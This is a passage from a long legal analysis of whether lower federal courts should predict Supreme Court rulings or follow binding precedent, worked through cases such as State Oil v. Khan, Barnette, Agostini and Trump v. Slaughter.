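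Even this practice has critics. Glassman's *Making State Law in Federal Court* argues that *Erie* does not tell federal courts how to determine state law, that the talk of prediction has confused them, and that they should use their own independent judgment. *Erie* cases also differ from cases under federal law. A federal judge applying Ohio law is working in another government's legal system and so has some reason to be modest about changing it. A federal district judge applying a federal statute belongs to the same judiciary as the justices, so it is less obvious that she should act only as their proxy.

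Another argument for the proxy model appeals to fairness between people whose cases come up at different times. *The Foreshadow Docket*, a review of a collection of philosophical essays on precedent, discusses a version by the law professor Nina Varsava. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had compared judges to authors who take turns writing a novel, each fitting a chapter to the ones before. Varsava adds that an author who can foresee the later chapters should fit hers to those as well, for example by preparing for Scrooge's redemption if she knows the other authors will redeem him. Similarly, if a higher court will change a rule whatever lower courts do now, Varsava thinks lower courts should already apply the new rule, so that similar people get similar treatment.

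The history of *Apodaca*, which allowed convictions by divided juries, shows the appeal of letting lower courts act on predictions. Suppose a Louisiana jury convicted two men by votes of ten to two. The first man's appeals ended in 2019, and the second man's were still pending in April 2020, when the Supreme Court overruled *Apodaca*. The second man could get a new trial, but the first could not, because the Court later refused to let prisoners use the new rule in federal court to reopen final convictions. A judge who had foreseen the change and acted on it could have treated the two men alike.

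But a judge who predicts a change that never comes creates a new inequality, because her litigant gets a rule that the courts applied to nobody before him and will apply to nobody after him. The fairness argument therefore depends on the accuracy of the prediction. The majority in *Spector* would have subjected one trucking company to a rule that its competitors did not face until 1977.

### Why a proxy might still not overrule

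Accepting the proxy model does not require accepting anticipatory overruling, because a deputy's job depends partly on what the superior has told him to do. Suppose a store manager tells her assistant to apply the written refund policy until she changes it. The assistant becomes sure that she now dislikes the policy and starts giving refunds it does not allow. He may be right about what she would do herself, but he has still ignored her instructions.

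The Supreme Court gave lower courts an instruction of this kind in *Rodriguez de Quijas* and made the point even more clearly in *Agostini*, which *The Foreshadow Docket* quotes. In *Agostini*, the justices overruled one of their own precedents but still wrote that the trial court had been right to apply it "unless and until this Court reinterpreted the binding precedent". If the trial judge had perfectly predicted the justices' votes and ruled accordingly, she would have reached their result, but by doing what they had told her to avoid.

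The Court has sensible reasons to bar lower courts from anticipating its overrulings. The justices may want to choose a case with clear facts, give Congress time to act, or consider how many people have relied on the old rule. The ban also keeps the law uniform in the meantime, because lower courts with different forecasts would otherwise apply different rules.

The ban limits prediction under the proxy model to cases where no precedent settles the question. That makes the theory much narrower than Hand's and easier to defend. Its weakness is that the ban lasts only as long as the justices want it. If most of them decided that lower courts should predict their votes even where a precedent applies, a lower court acting as their proxy would have to do so. Under the hierarchy theory, by contrast, a precedent binds because the Court decided it, whatever the justices now prefer.

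### Three grounds that give different answers

Judges and scholars have defended prediction on three grounds: that law is a forecast of what courts will do, as Holmes thought; that the lower court is the higher court's delegate; and that a ruling that a higher court will reverse wastes the parties' time and money. These grounds can require opposite rulings in the same case.

Suppose a Supreme Court precedent favors an employer. A district judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the justices would overrule it if they heard the case. The court of appeals above her always follows Supreme Court precedent, even when the justices seem likely to overrule it. The loser will appeal as far as possible, but there is only a 5% chance that the Supreme Court will take the case.

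The court of appeals will affirm the judge's ruling if she follows the precedent and will certainly reverse her if she departs from it. Either way, there is a 4.5% chance (90% of 5%) that the Supreme Court will then reverse the court of appeals, so the employer has a 95.5% chance of winning in the end.

| Ground for predicting | What the judge should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law is what courts will do in fact | Follow the precedent | The employer has a 95.5% chance of winning in the end |
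| She is the Supreme Court's delegate | Depart from it | The justices would probably overrule it if they heard the case |
| Reversal wastes money | Follow it | The court of appeals will certainly reverse a departure |

Only the delegate argument supports a departure, and only if the judge ignores the Court's instruction not to overrule in advance. The other two arguments support obedience, because the judges who will hear the appeal are obedient. If the court of appeals also counted votes, all three arguments would favor departing. So the arguments from Holmes and from the burden of reversal give each judge a reason to follow the existing practice of the judges above her, but they can't establish which practice a judiciary should adopt.

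A court of appeals has only the Supreme Court above it, so the cost of reversal is also a weak argument for its departing from the precedent. With the same figures, the chance of reversal is 4.5% if the court follows the precedent and 0.5% if it departs, a difference of only four percentage points. Even that difference overstates the savings, because once the justices take a case, the parties pay for lawyers in the Supreme Court whether it affirms or reverses. A reversal adds mainly the cost of any further proceedings.

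### Whose votes, and votes on what

"What the higher court would do" can mean several things. Suppose four justices have written that they would overrule a precedent, and four others would keep it. The ninth justice has not stated a view, but a lower-court judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the ninth would vote to overrule. On that estimate, the precedent would have a 70% chance of surviving if the nine justices heard the case today.

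But the case will not reach them for two years, and one of the precedent's defenders has announced that she will retire before then. Her replacement is 80% likely to vote to overrule. The precedent will then survive only if the undecided justice and the new one both vote to keep it. The chance of that is 70% of 20%, or 14%. The lower-court judge should follow the precedent if she is predicting today's Court and abandon it if she is predicting the Court that will hear the appeal.

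Hand's phrase "the event of an appeal" suggests that a judge should predict the Court that will hear the appeal. By the time the justices decided *Spector* in 1951, four of the nine had been replaced since his dissent. But to predict a future Court, a judge may have to guess who will win a presidential election and whom the Senate will confirm. If she predicts today's Court instead, she may give the parties a decision that no actual group of justices would have given them.

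Counting votes is also less reliable than it looks. Suppose four justices will certainly keep a precedent, and each of the other five is 80% likely to vote against it. Overruling requires all five votes, and if the votes are independent, the chance of getting them is only 33%, even though a judge who counted five likely votes might feel fairly confident. Each of the five would have to be about 87% likely to vote against the precedent for the chance of overruling to reach 50%. Justices who think alike tend to vote together, which raises the chance that all five will vote to overrule, but it cannot exceed the 80% chance that any one of them will.

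There is a further problem if the justices agree on the result for different reasons. Take again the driver who sues a police officer for searching her car. To win, she must show both that the search was illegal and that the law allows her to collect damages. Suppose the nine justices divide into three groups:

| Justices | Was the search illegal? | Can she collect damages? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
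| Three | Yes | Yes | Driver wins |
| Three | Yes | No | Officer wins |
| Three | No | Yes | Officer wins |
| The whole Court | Yes, 6–3 | Yes, 6–3 | Officer wins, 6–3 |

Most of the justices agree with the driver on each question, but most of them vote against her. Scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A lower-court judge who predicts the vote should rule for the officer, while one who predicts the Court's answer to each legal question should rule for the driver. The judge who predicts the vote will have trouble writing an opinion, because a majority of the Court would reject any reason she could give.

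Law professor William Baude wrote *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?* for The Volokh Conspiracy the day after the Court decided *Hughes v. United States* (2018). The parties in *Hughes* had argued over how lower courts should read an earlier decision in which the justices split 4–1–4 and no opinion had a majority. The Court resolved the case without answering that question. At oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts had said forcefully that lower courts should try to predict what the justices will do. That was surprising, given how often the Court has told them not to.

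### Dorf's objection

Dorf made the best-known case against prediction in a 1995 article, *Prediction and the Rule of Law*. He objected that a court that decides by prediction equates the law with the views of the particular people who happen to be judges. The rule of law is supposed to mean that people live under rules, not the preferences of whoever holds office.

Baude gives the example of Samuel Alito replacing Sandra Day O'Connor on the Supreme Court in 2006. A law professor could then have listed the 5–4 decisions that seemed likely to be overruled, on subjects such as abortion, campaign finance and affirmative action. If lower courts decided cases by predicting the Supreme Court's rulings, the law on all those subjects could have changed for every district judge in the country on the day Alito took his seat, even though no legislature had changed a statute and the Court had not yet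 overruled any of those decisions.

The prediction theory would also change what lawyers argue. Dorf observes that no sensible advocate tells a judge that her conservatism is a reason to rule against a criminal defendant. But if a district judge's duty is to predict how the justices would vote, their politics and past careers are relevant evidence, and a lawyer who leaves them out is neglecting the client.

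One reply is that judges could predict only from the justices' published opinions and ignore their biographies. This would make prediction look much more like ordinary legal reasoning and keep the worst arguments out of court. But it would also make predictions less accurate, especially for a new justice who has written little. Anyone who accepts that loss concedes that accurate prediction is not all that matters, and must then explain why predictions based on opinions alone should override a precedent.

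A bolder reply is that precedents also come from particular people. A 5–4 decision from 1972 records the views of five justices who have since died or retired. A judge does not obviously serve the rule of law by preferring their views to those of the Court's current majority.

The difference is that the justices of 1972 heard a case, voted and published their reasons, and the current five have not yet done so on this question. A bill does not repeal a statute just because most members of Congress are known to support it, and people may keep relying on the statute until Congress votes. The same distinction between holding a view and acting on it officially applies to courts, and it is probably the best argument against letting a count of expected votes displace a precedent.

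Prediction is easier to defend where no precedent applies. A judge who does not predict will then use her own judgment, and with hundreds of district judges, the result may depend heavily on who gets the case. Abramowicz argues that predictive systems can average over the likely decisions of several people, which makes results more consistent and reduces the effect of any one decision-maker's bias. If every district judge forecasts the same nine justices, Dorf's concern about personal rule arguably counts in favor of prediction.

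That defense depends on judges forecasting well and honestly. The Court is at least somewhat predictable. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, reports a computer model that correctly predicted 82% of the cases in a recent term. But Abramowicz notes that when officials merely have a legal duty to predict, those who predict badly suffer at most a small loss of reputation. A judge who wants a certain result may also easily believe that the justices want it.

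### Rulings that call for a forecast

Dorf accepts that judges may properly predict other judges' rulings in a few contexts. Temporary orders are a plausible example. A court deciding whether to suspend a ruling during an appeal must consider, among other things, how likely the appeal is to succeed. Because the legal test requires a forecast, a judge who makes one is applying the law rather than replacing it.

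*The Foreshadow Docket* points out that a trial judge considering a temporary injunction is usually predicting her own final ruling. Suppose the Supreme Court has issued an emergency order in a similar case that suggests it may change the law. That order is relevant to her prediction only if she expects the Court to change the law before she makes her final ruling. If she expects to rule first, she will still have to apply the old precedent.

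The justices' hints can also be wrong. In 2022, the Court suspended a lower court's order blocking Alabama's congressional map. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the lower court had correctly applied established law and that the majority was acting on an untested view that the law needed to change. The next year, after full argument, the Court upheld the lower court's order. Judges who had treated the suspension as a forecast of new law would have been mistaken.

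Part of the explanation may be that such orders do not require much confidence that a party will win. One standard requires only a "fair prospect" of winning. If a 40% chance is enough to meet it, other courts can infer from an emergency order only that the justices put the chance at 40% or more. A judge whose own test requires a party to be more likely than not to win cannot tell from the order whether the party meets that test.

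### The advice that prediction loses

A lower court that only predicts the higher court's decision gives that court no advice. In the percolation model described earlier, lower-court rulings help the Supreme Court find the better rule because each court has used its own judgment. If the lower courts were only predicting the justices' decisions, their rulings would show only what the justices already appeared to think.

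Rulings that predict the justices' views can be worse than no rulings at all. Suppose the justices lean slightly toward one reading of a statute and reveal this in a passing remark. Ten courts of appeals notice and adopt that reading. When the question reaches the Supreme Court, the justices see that ten courts agree and become more confident, although they have learned only that their remark was clear. Something like this may have happened after the *Hazen Paper* remark about age discrimination, though the justices were not misled in the end.

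The objection is weaker where a precedent controls the case. A judge who obeys a precedent gives no advice through her ruling either, so the authority model does no better there. The two models differ on open questions, where the authority model leaves a judge free to say what she thinks the law is, and where the justices have the most to learn.

A predicting judge could still explain in her opinion why she would have ruled differently. Some would, but a judge who knows that her own view cannot affect the result has less reason to work it out. A more promising answer is for her to predict what the justices would decide after hearing the best arguments on both sides, including any they have not yet considered. She would then have to find and weigh those arguments herself, which would make her opinion useful to the Court, but she would be doing nearly the same work as a judge who decides for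 herself.

### Baude's four claims

Baude's post divides the "predictive model" into four claims and points out that a person can accept some of them and reject others.

The most ambitious claim is that lower courts may engage in anticipatory overruling. Baude says he strongly favors it, but the Supreme Court has rejected it outright. The claim is most plausible if, as he suggests, prediction might limit a judge's independent judgment instead of replacing it. A judge would then depart from a precedent only if she thought it was wrong and expected the justices to agree. This is more cautious than simply predicting the justices' votes, but it assumes that a judge's basic duty is to the law as it would be without mistaken precedents. Anyone who thinks Article III requires lower courts to follow the Supreme Court will reject that assumption, and therefore the claim.

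Baude is less open to the claim that lower courts should apply precedents differently because the Court's membership has changed. This claim is more modest than anticipatory overruling, since a judge could leave a precedent standing but read it less generously after one of its defenders retires. Dorf's objection also applies most strongly to this claim, because the only change is in who holds the office.

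He generally favors the claim that lower courts may treat precedent differently, or ignore it, when the Supreme Court cannot review the case. This claim fits a predictive theory aimed at avoiding reversals, since a judge whom nobody can reverse would have no reason to predict. But it contradicts a theory based on Hand's reasoning, which gives her more reason to predict because her ruling will be final. The claim also shares the problems of the appellate-jurisdiction theory.

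The remaining claim is that lower courts should follow the general direction of the Supreme Court's decisions in an area of law, as well as its specific holdings. Baude's examples include arbitration and qualified immunity, a defense that protects officials from many lawsuits for damages. In such areas, the Court takes case after case, usually to reverse, and usually in the same direction. Baude suggests that at some point lower courts are perhaps supposed to recognize the pattern and follow it.

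This claim holds up best, largely because it does not depend on prediction. A long series of decisions is itself law, and a judge can read the decisions together without guessing how anyone will vote. But it is hard to decide what counts as drift. Under Bradley and Grove's proposed "decisional authority model," lower courts may give a precedent less weight if the Supreme Court has criticized, distinguished or narrowed it in binding decisions. Lower courts may not rely on separate opinions, the Court's failure to cite the precedent, changes in related areas of law, or a general shift in how the justices interpret legal texts. Only some of what Baude calls drift would pass this test.

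*Bivens* (1971) shows the difference. In that case, the Court allowed people to sue federal officers for damages over constitutional violations. It has never overruled *Bivens*, but it has rejected every such claim it has considered since 1980 and now calls the remedy "disfavored". Under Bradley and Grove's model, those decisions should make a lower court very reluctant to allow a new kind of claim, but the court should still let a case proceed if it is the same as *Bivens* itself. A judge who decided purely by prediction would dismiss even that case if she thought five justices would now reject it.

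## Decided cases in which the theories give different answers

The five theories give different answers mainly when a precedent plainly covers a case and the higher court seems ready to abandon it. *State Oil v. Khan* (1997) is the clearest example, because the court of appeals said it expected the Supreme Court to overrule the precedent but applied it anyway.

### A court that obeyed

Barkat Khan leased a gas station in Illinois from State Oil, which also supplied his gasoline. State Oil suggested a retail price and charged him 3.25 cents a gallon less. Khan could charge drivers more, but the extra would go to State Oil, so he had no reason to. After he fell behind on his rent and lost control of the station, he sued, arguing that the arrangement illegally capped his prices.

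Under *Albrecht v. Herald Co.* (1968), a supplier that set a maximum price for its dealers broke antitrust law whether or not the cap harmed competition. Many economists thought this perverse, because a supplier usually wants a cap to stop a dealer with few local rivals from overcharging, which tends to benefit customers. The Supreme Court's later antitrust decisions also rejected much of the reasoning behind *Albrecht*.

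The trial judge ruled for State Oil because Khan had not shown any harm to competition. In 1996, the court of appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed, in an opinion by Richard Posner, one of the country's leading antitrust scholars. He wrote that *Albrecht* had been unsound from the start and had "increasingly wobbly, moth-eaten foundations", and that he expected the Supreme Court to overrule it someday. Since the Supreme Court had not yet done so, the court of appeals applied *Albrecht* and ruled for Khan.

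Fourteen months later, all nine justices voted to overrule *Albrecht*. They vacated Posner's judgment, quoted his description of the precedent with approval, and said he had been right to follow it. The case went back to the Seventh Circuit, which ruled for State Oil in 1998.

| Theory | What the Seventh Circuit should have done in 1996 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Apply *Albrecht* | Only the Supreme Court could overrule it |
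| Uniformity | Apply it while other circuits do | Otherwise dealers in Illinois lose cases that dealers elsewhere win |
| Error costs, judged case by case | Probably rule for State Oil | An expert judge, most economists and later decisions all pointed the same way |
| Error costs, with a fixed rule | Apply *Albrecht* | Judges who may depart when they feel sure will depart too often |
| Prediction | Rule for State Oil | The justices would probably reject *Albrecht* if they heard the case |
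| Proxy | Rule for State Oil, unless the ban on anticipating counts as an instruction | The justices wanted that result, but they also wanted to announce it themselves |

Because Posner followed precedent, State Oil had to pay to go to the Supreme Court to win a case it had already won in the trial court. Khan paid for two more rounds of litigation and still lost. If Posner had acted on his prediction, Khan would have lost in 1996 and could have decided then whether to continue.

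State Oil was also lucky, because the Supreme Court denies the great majority of petitions. If it had denied this one, the case would have returned to the trial court to be decided under *Albrecht*. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so State Oil might have had to pay that much under a rule that no justice would have defended.

But if Posner had departed from *Albrecht* and ruled for State Oil, the justices would have had less reason to take the case, since they agreed with that result. *Albrecht* might then have survived for years in the other circuits. By ruling against State Oil and explaining why the precedent was wrong, Posner gave the Court an opportunity to overrule it and an argument for doing so. State Oil bore the burden of a change that benefited every other supplier in the country.

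Posner could also have narrowed *Albrecht*. State Oil had not forbidden Khan to raise his prices, so a court could have limited the precedent to outright caps. Posner thought the difference did not matter, because the contract made a higher price worthless to Khan. Narrowing the precedent would have spared State Oil the appeal, but Posner would have had to rely on a distinction he did not believe in.

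### A court that counted votes

In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that public schools could expel children who refused to salute the flag. The children were Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard the salute as idolatry. Two years later, in *Jones v. Opelika*, three of the justices who had joined the majority wrote that they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong.

West Virginia had meanwhile made the salute compulsory. The state treated expelled children as unlawfully absent from school, and their parents could be fined and jailed for up to thirty days. Several Witness families, including the Barnettes, sued before a three-judge district court.

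Judge John Parker wrote in October 1942 that his court would ordinarily follow a Supreme Court decision whether or not it agreed. But four of the seven justices remaining from *Gobitis* had publicly called that decision unsound. He and his colleagues also thought the compulsory salute violated religious liberty, and he wrote that they would be "recreant to our duty as judges" if they followed *Gobitis* blindly. They ordered the state to stop enforcing the rule against Witnesses. In June 1943, the Supreme Court affirmed by six votes to three in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, overruled *Gobitis*, and did not criticize the lower court for not following it.

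Parker's count was weaker than the result makes it look. He had four votes out of nine and needed a fifth. Of the two seats that might have supplied it, one had just become vacant and the other belonged to Robert Jackson, who had voted against the Witnesses in *Opelika* four months earlier. A careful forecaster would have had little reason to count on Jackson, who went on to vote for the families and write the Court's opinion.

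Under the hierarchy theory, Parker should have ruled against the families, and the children would have stayed out of school for about eight more months. This case is harder for the theory than *Khan* because State Oil mainly risked money, whereas nobody could later restore the children's lost schooling or the days their parents spent in jail.

Two facts limit what the case can support. First, the state could appeal directly to the Supreme Court, which had to decide the appeal, so a wrong guess would not have lasted long, whereas a court of appeals that guesses wrong today may never be corrected. Second, Parker and his colleagues departed from *Gobitis* because they thought it was wrong and expected the justices to agree, so they were not simply predicting. William Baude suggests this cautious version of anticipatory overruling.

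### The 1989 rule and the puzzle in *Agostini*

The Supreme Court stopped tolerating such departures in *Rodriguez de Quijas*. Investors who had put about $400,000 into securities through the broker Shearson had signed agreements to arbitrate any dispute, but they sued for fraud after losing money. *Wilko v. Swan* (1953) allowed investors to take claims under the Securities Act of 1933 to court despite such an agreement. But in 1987, the Court had required arbitration of claims under a companion statute from 1934 and had remarked that the mistrust of arbitration in *Wilko* was hard to reconcile with its more recent views.

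The court of appeals concluded that *Wilko* was obsolete and sent the investors to arbitration. The Supreme Court affirmed that result by five votes to four and overruled *Wilko*, but it also told lower courts to follow the case that directly controls. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, called the lower court's refusal to follow *Wilko* "an indefensible brand of judicial activism".

The Supreme Court affirmed the lower court's judgment in *Rodriguez de Quijas*, although that court had departed from precedent, and vacated the Seventh Circuit's judgment in *Khan*, although that court had followed it. In both cases the new rule applied to the parties. The Supreme Court's approval or disapproval of the lower judges had no effect on who won, but it did affect those judges' reputations and the behavior of future judges.

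*Agostini v. Felton* (1997) made the rule harder to explain. In *Aguilar v. Felton* (1985), the Court had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. The city complied by leasing other rooms and parking mobile classrooms nearby, which cost more than $100 million. In 1994, five justices wrote in separate opinions that the Court should reconsider or overrule *Aguilar*. The city and a group of parents then asked the trial court to lift its order, relying on a procedural rule that allows this when the law has changed significantly.

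The Supreme Court concluded that the five justices' separate opinions had not changed the law, but that its own decisions since 1985 had. Those decisions had rejected the assumptions behind *Aguilar*, so *Aguilar* was no longer good law. The trial judge had still been right to apply it until the Court said so.

The last two claims are hard to accept together. If the later decisions had already changed the law, the trial judge was right to apply a rule that was no longer the law. If they had not, the law was still the same when the city made its request, and the Court itself changed it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made roughly this second objection in her dissent.

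The best way to reconcile them is to separate what the law is from who may declare it. A clerk at a records office may be certain that a court will annul a marriage because one spouse was already married. She must still list the couple as married until the court rules, even though the ruling may treat the marriage as void from the beginning. Similarly, a trial judge could believe that *Aguilar* was no longer good law without having authority to declare it. This distinction fits the hierarchy theory well, because it treats the Supreme Court's rank as determining who may declare the law, but it fits the prediction theory badly, because a judge who predicts has no reason to wait for the Court's announcement.

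### Critics of the rule

Bradford, in *Following Dead Precedent*, thinks the Supreme Court was wrong to reject anticipatory overruling. Margaret Kniffin defended the practice by courts of appeals in 1982, seven years before *Rodriguez de Quijas*. *Khan* illustrates why both writers favor it. Without anticipatory overruling, a party has to lose under a rule that hardly any judge believes in and then persuade the Supreme Court to take the case. If the party cannot afford this, or the Court denies its petition, the loss stands.

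Bhagwat's objection rests on the nature of judging. Lower courts share the judicial power with the Supreme Court, and in his view that power includes working out the current law from all the Court's decisions. The later decisions that undermined *Wilko* were as binding as *Wilko* itself, so a judge who must follow the older case because it is closer to the facts has to disregard part of the Court's law. This objection is more troubling than a complaint about cost because it comes from within the authority model and does not require judges to predict how anyone will vote.

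A defender of the 1989 rule can reply to Bhagwat that any body of law needs a way to settle conflicts between its parts. Courts often apply a specific statute over a general one, even if the general one is newer. The 1989 rule does something similar for precedents, and judges still follow the later cases on everything the older one does not directly control.

Defenders of the rule also have evidence that judges and lawyers conclude too soon that the Supreme Court has abandoned a precedent. After the Court decided a school prayer case in 1992 without using the *Lemon* test, some observers assumed it had dropped the test. *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* recounts that the Court returned to it one year later. In 2005, a majority relied on *Lemon* to strike down displays of the Ten Commandments in two courthouses, though on the same day a plurality declined to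 use it in upholding another display. The Court did not abandon the test until 2022.

The Court enforced the rule again in October 2016, in *Bosse v. Oklahoma*. A state court had let a murder victim's relatives recommend the death penalty to the jury. A 1987 decision prohibited this, but the state court thought that the justices had implicitly overruled all of that decision in 1991, when they expressly overruled only part of it. If the state court was wrong, its mistake could have contributed to an execution. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment without hearing argument.

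These replies are strongest when the signs are mixed. They do less to justify what happened in *Khan*, where nobody seriously defended *Albrecht*. An exception for precedents that every informed judge considers dead would have covered *Khan* but not *Lemon* in 1992. But the court in *Bosse* presumably thought its case was clear too.

### Signals from the justices

Re proposes a middle position he calls the signals model. A signal is official but informal guidance from the justices, such as an order suspending a lower court's ruling, a refusal to hear a case, or a remark at oral argument. In SCOTUSblog's *When lower courts don't follow Supreme Court precedent*, he suggests treating signals as a new tier of precedent, below full decisions. Lower courts could use them to answer new questions or resolve ambiguities in older cases, but not to override a clear majority ruling. Because informal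 cues are easy to misread, he thinks lower courts should generally follow them only when a majority of the justices issued them deliberately.

This use of signals is narrower than the one the prediction theory supports. In *Khan*, a signal could have helped Posner decide whether *Albrecht* covered State Oil's unusual contract, but it could not have let him disregard *Albrecht* if it clearly applied. In *Barnette*, Parker had only the views of four justices in separate opinions, which were not a majority and could not displace *Gobitis*.

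Same-sex marriage was a closer case. In *Baker v. Nelson* (1972), the Supreme Court had rejected a claim to a right to same-sex marriage in a single sentence, without full argument. In October 2014, it refused to review several decisions that had recognized the right, which let those decisions take effect. The Sixth Circuit considered whether these refusals were a signal that recognition of the right was inevitable, decided that they were not, and followed *Baker*. The Supreme Court reversed the Sixth Circuit the next year in *Obergefell v. Hodges* and overruled *Baker*.

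Re thinks the refusals sent a strong signal that lower courts need no longer follow *Baker*. His model allows this only because *Baker* was a summary ruling. The Court had said in 1975 that lower courts must follow such rulings "except when doctrinal developments indicate otherwise", and it has not extended that exception to full decisions. Even so, a refusal to hear a case is poor evidence of the justices' views, since they may refuse for many reasons and usually do not say why.

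The justices disagree about how much lower courts should read into such orders. After the Court issued emergency orders about employers' religious objections to covering contraception, one court of appeals treated them as a sign of the Court's views. When the Court addressed the dispute in 2016, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ginsburg, warned lower courts not to read its orders that way. In 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch took nearly the opposite view. As Fred Smith recounts in a review for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, Gorsuch accused lower courts of "defiance" because, in a dispute over research grants, they had distinguished an earlier emergency order. Four other justices agreed with the lower courts that the cases were different.

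A lower judge in that position cannot avoid criticism by trying harder, because emergency orders often come with few reasons or none, and she has to guess at the principle behind an order before she can follow it. Re's requirement that a majority issue the signal deliberately would exclude many of these orders, or at least many of the broad principles that judges might draw from them.

### Counting only binding decisions

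Bradley and Grove offer a different compromise. They accept the authority model but think it is usually stated too crudely, because a judge who reads only the original opinion will misunderstand the current law. The *Bivens* precedent, for example, now consists of the 1971 decision and every later case that extended or limited it. Their decisional authority model therefore lets lower courts consider some of five signs that a precedent has lost favor.

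| Sign of disfavor | Example | May a lower court rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The justices criticize the precedent | Justice Antonin Scalia compared *Lemon* to a ghoul in a horror movie | Only if the criticism is in a binding decision, which Scalia's was not |
| The Court distinguishes or narrows it | In 2017, the Court told judges to consider reasons against any *Bivens* claim that differs meaningfully from its earlier cases | Yes, if it does so in a binding decision |
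| The Court does not cite it | After 2016, the Court stopped deferring to agencies under *Chevron* | No |
| Decisions in related areas seem inconsistent with it | The Court demanded clear authority from Congress for major agency actions, which left less room for *Chevron* | No |
| The Court changes its general method | The Court became unwilling to infer a right to sue from a statute, which makes *Bivens* look out of date | No |

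Their main reason is that the power to change federal law belongs to a majority of the Court. If lower courts gave weight to separate opinions, a few justices could weaken a precedent that they did not have the votes to overrule. This concern is realistic because justices now address lower courts directly. Bradley and Grove cite a 2024 opinion in which Gorsuch, writing for himself and two other justices, told lower courts that they "would be wise to take heed".

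Separate opinions can add up to a majority against a precedent, as they did in *Agostini*. But justices who reject a precedent for different reasons have not agreed on what should replace it, and they may still keep it because people have relied on it. The model therefore gives the same result as the Court did in *Agostini* and answers Dorf's objection that prediction reduces the law to the views of current officeholders. It also implies that the families in *Barnette* should have lost before Judge Parker.

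The Court's silence about a precedent and changes in neighboring areas of law are unreliable signals for another reason. The Court may fail to cite a precedent because the parties did not argue about it or because the justices could not agree on what to say. Bradley and Grove found that lower courts mostly kept applying *Lemon* and *Chevron* until the Court formally rejected them. One appeals court said in 2009, "While the Supreme Court may be free to ignore *Lemon*, this court is not."

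The five categories are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Before *Rodriguez de Quijas*, a majority had criticized the reasoning of *Wilko* in a binding decision, which counts under the model. But that decision was about a different statute, so it was also a development in a related area, which does not count. Even if a judge counts the criticism, the model does not specify exactly how much weight *Wilko* loses. The safest reading is probably that a judge may refuse to extend a disfavored precedent to new situations but must apply it to the situation it decided.

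Lower courts would also need the Supreme Court's cooperation. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a school district had stopped a football coach from praying on the field after games, and the court of appeals ruled for the district partly on the basis of *Lemon*. No earlier majority had overruled the *Lemon* test, so the court of appeals had done what Posner did in *Khan*. The Supreme Court nevertheless said that it had "long ago abandoned" *Lemon* and that the court of appeals had "erred" by relying on it. The dissenting justices understood *Kennedy* itself as the decision that overruled *Lemon*.

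Bradley and Grove conclude that the Court, too, should express disfavor only through binding decisions. That would be fairer to lower courts, but nobody can make the justices comply, so a judge who follows the model may still be reversed, as in *Kennedy*.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The politically important U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) tested lower courts' duty to follow higher courts. In March 2025, President Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. A statute allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he did not allege any of these. The Court had upheld this protection for the commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

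By 2025, a majority of the Court had narrowed *Humphrey's* in binding decisions and had written that the case's account of the commission's powers "has not withstood the test of time". In May 2025 the Court gave a newer signal by suspending the reinstatement of Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board whom Trump had also fired. Lower courts had relied on *Humphrey's* to protect her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), but the Supreme Court thought the government would probably show that the board exercised considerable executive power.

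The district judge in Slaughter's case nevertheless followed *Humphrey's* and ordered the government to let her return to work. The government asked the court of appeals to suspend the order. A divided panel refused, saying the government had "no prospect of success on appeal". It distinguished Wilcox's case because she had served on a different agency, whereas William Humphrey, like Slaughter, had been a trade commissioner.

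The panel's statement correctly described what a court of appeals could do while *Humphrey's* stood, but it was badly wrong as a forecast of what the Supreme Court would do. Under the legal test for suspending a ruling, a court considers the chance of success on appeal. The panel took this to mean success in its own court, which had to follow the precedent. Learned Hand would have considered how the justices would rule and might well have suspended the order.

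Both middle positions support the panel. Under Re's model, the order in Wilcox's case could help a judge decide the uncertain question of whether *Humphrey's* covered the labor board, but it could not override a clear ruling about the trade commission. Under Bradley and Grove's model, the Court's criticism and narrowing of *Humphrey's* gave judges a reason not to extend it, but Slaughter's case did not require extending it.

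The Supreme Court suspended the district judge's order and took the case before the court of appeals could decide it. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 for the president. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that *Humphrey's* now meant only that an agency with no executive power need not answer to the president. He added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

The majority did not fault the lower courts for applying *Humphrey's*. Roberts reported that the district court "considered itself bound", without praising its obedience, as the justices had praised Posner's in *Khan*, or calling it an error, as the Court had in *Kennedy*. But his opinion has the same tension as *Agostini*. He described the Court as having given up the main premise of *Humphrey's* long ago, which makes it hard to say what law the district judge was applying in 2025. The same distinction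 between what the law is and who may declare it would explain why the judge was still right.

Roberts also used the lower courts' work as an argument against the precedent. To show that "no one knows how to apply *Humphrey's* in practice", he listed five competing accounts of which agencies it protected, four from lower-court judges' opinions and one from Slaughter's own lawyers. The judges had tried to follow *Humphrey's* faithfully or to confine it, so a higher court can get evidence that a precedent is unworkable from judges who obey it as well as from those who defy it.

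The lower courts' obedience harmed the government less in this case than it had harmed State Oil, because the Supreme Court intervened quickly. The justices suspended the order based on a forecast of their own decision, so the lower courts did not have to act on one. The Court can intervene this way in only a few cases, and it is much more likely to do so for a president than for the owner of a gas station.

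Even a judge who had correctly predicted the end of *Humphrey's* could have wrongly assumed that every similar protection would fall with it. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

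## Studies of what lower courts do

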